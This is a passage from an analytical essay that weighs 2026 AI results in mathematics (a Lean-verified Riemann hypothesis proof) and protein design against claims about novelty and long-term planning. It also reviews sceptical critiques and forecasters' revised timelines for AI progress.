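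The records are real, and AI reached the first two far faster than people had managed before. But the records are weak evidence about the novelty claim, because people supplied the method and the models searched further with it. A model that could do only this would still be very useful wherever experts know a good procedure but lack the time to apply it widely.

### Designing proteins

Biology is a different kind of test because no formal rules determine whether a design works. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and one that binds to the right target can become a drug. Researchers usually design new proteins with specialised models trained on protein data. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, that its general-purpose models could do some of this design work with reasoning and code.

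According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), the model first proposed how a small protein might attach to a target called IL-7Rα. It then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the attachment. Specialised models still chose the amino-acid sequences for the first round of laboratory tests and screened the candidates.

| Laboratory test | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
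|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies, which are small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

For each of the five targets, at least one of the small proteins bound successfully. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a leading specialised model, reported a success rate of 19%, though OpenAI's test may have been easier or harder. The high rates in the other two tests come from redesigning proteins that already bound to their targets, which is more like editing a protein than inventing one.

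A protein that nobody has made before is a new case in the ordinary sense, and its laboratory result can't have been in the training data. This is evidence that a model can apply general knowledge and programming outside mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about long-term planning. Laboratory tests showed clearly whether each design worked, and a failure rate of one in ten, or even nine in ten, did no harm to the next attempt, whereas a firm that replaced its bankrupt supplier with one that failed nine times in ten would soon go out of business.

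### What these results count against

The discoveries refute the claim that language models can only repeat what people have written. They also refute most of the 2025 argument about original insight, at least in mathematics. They don't contradict the theoretical bound on pure imitation, because developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, and Lean supplies information that no human demonstrator gave.

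A sceptic such as Benson-Tilsen could reply that Claude combined known concepts without forming a new one, which is a fair reading of the published description of the Riemann proof. But the combination solved a problem that had been open for 167 years. If recombination can achieve that much, whether models originate ideas or only recombine them is a poor guide to what they will be unable to do. The distinction may still matter for how they solve problems, since a person with the right new concept might have needed far fewer than 17 million lines.

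The Riemann proof is useful evidence on the length claim, but it is hard to interpret. Weeks of work led to one result, and a wrong choice of approach early on could have wasted all of it. However, people know only the path that succeeded. Alpöge could also abandon a failed approach and start again from the same position, because a mathematical problem doesn't change while someone works on it.

The owner of the small firm has none of these advantages. A price cut in June can't be undone in July, because customers and the competitor will already have reacted to it. No kernel can confirm that the owner has understood the fall in sales correctly, and someone may change the rules at any point. Mathematics can therefore be extremely novel without presenting these difficulties. Solving the Riemann hypothesis shows that models can help find a way through an unfamiliar problem when the problem stays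 fixed while they work on it.

An incident on the day of Alpöge's announcement is perhaps more relevant to work that no program can check. According to Torres, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a different proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people had found problems in it using AI models. Evaluating an argument in ordinary prose requires some judgement, although mathematical prose is far more exact than a business plan.

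### The sceptical reading

Gebru and Bender (2026), in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, argue that AI companies spent months exaggerating what their systems could do. They write that experts who examined the mathematical breakthroughs found them less novel than they first appeared. They also object to describing software as if it were a person, because this makes products look powerful and shifts responsibility away from the companies that make them. They advise policymakers to rely on independent experts.

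The essay came out in September, before the quasi-Riemann and Riemann proofs. Those later results do well by its standard. Independent mathematicians checked the Riemann proof with tools that Anthropic doesn't control, and outside experts have studied the quasi-Riemann proof in detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of very capable AI. So it wasn't a problem that a company chose because it happened to suit AI, which is a good answer to Ruthenis's second objection, about easy problems.

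Novelty is harder to settle, because every proof uses earlier work. *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers on the unit distance conjecture in geometry, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. Gowers wrote that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but no human has been credited with the solution, and he thinks none should be. Human mathematicians use earlier work too, so that alone can't show that a result is unoriginal.

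Gebru and Bender's concern about companies' accounts still applies to the question of who did what. Lean can verify the theorem, but the account of its discovery comes from Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who announced the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut. He rejects any cynical reading of the timing, though outsiders can't tell how often he steered Claude away from a bad approach, how many approaches failed or how much the work cost. These details matter for the hypothesis because an expert who regularly redirects a model is doing part of its long-term planning. Complete logs of the attempts, including the failures, would largely answer Ruthenis's third objection, about who selected the ideas.

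### How forecasters changed their minds

Few forecasters expected the proof so soon. Mowshowitz reports that as recently as July, the forecasting site Metaculus projected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it projected one around 2035, though some of those forecasts were probably out of date. Claude itself had put the probability of a solution within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Afterwards, a betting market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 jumped from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

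In October, Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions and concluded that this was part of a wider pattern in which almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

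Both benchmark results and revenue surprised forecasters. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. Customers evidently find the systems useful outside tests. But revenue can grow quickly while people do all the planning, so using Todd's results to predict autonomous management assumes that the skills behind past growth will carry over to management.

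Cotra had already revised in March, after underestimating how long a software task models could complete. That revision reflected the view that very long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones. Cotra suggested one possible exception, a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. The Riemann proof is close to that exception, and an AI system contributed heavily to it within eight months. The proof doesn't settle whether such work can be divided up, because 819,000 lemmas are easy to hand out only after someone has decided which ones to prove.

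Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because progress in mathematics was so fast. In 2025, he had treated the lack of continual learning as the main obstacle. His new forecast assumes either that developers will soon achieve continual learning or that AI research, like mathematics, can advance a long way without it. AI research involves many quick experiments with measurable results, but it also requires deciding what is worth measuring, and METR found the models weaker at that.

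Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. A likely reason appears in Erdil's 2024 essay on Moravec's paradox. Erdil predicted there that AI would automate research before plumbing and that data on management would be very scarce, so success in mathematics would not imply similar success elsewhere.

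Patel and Erdil disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. Erdil's full automation includes plumbing and other physical work, while Patel's milestone of matching the best experts in every field need not. Both forecasts could be right if a model reached Patel's milestone in 2030 and robots took another ten years. They conflict more directly over whether abilities developed on tasks with easily checked answers will spread quickly to managing a firm, where data are scarce and results arrive late.
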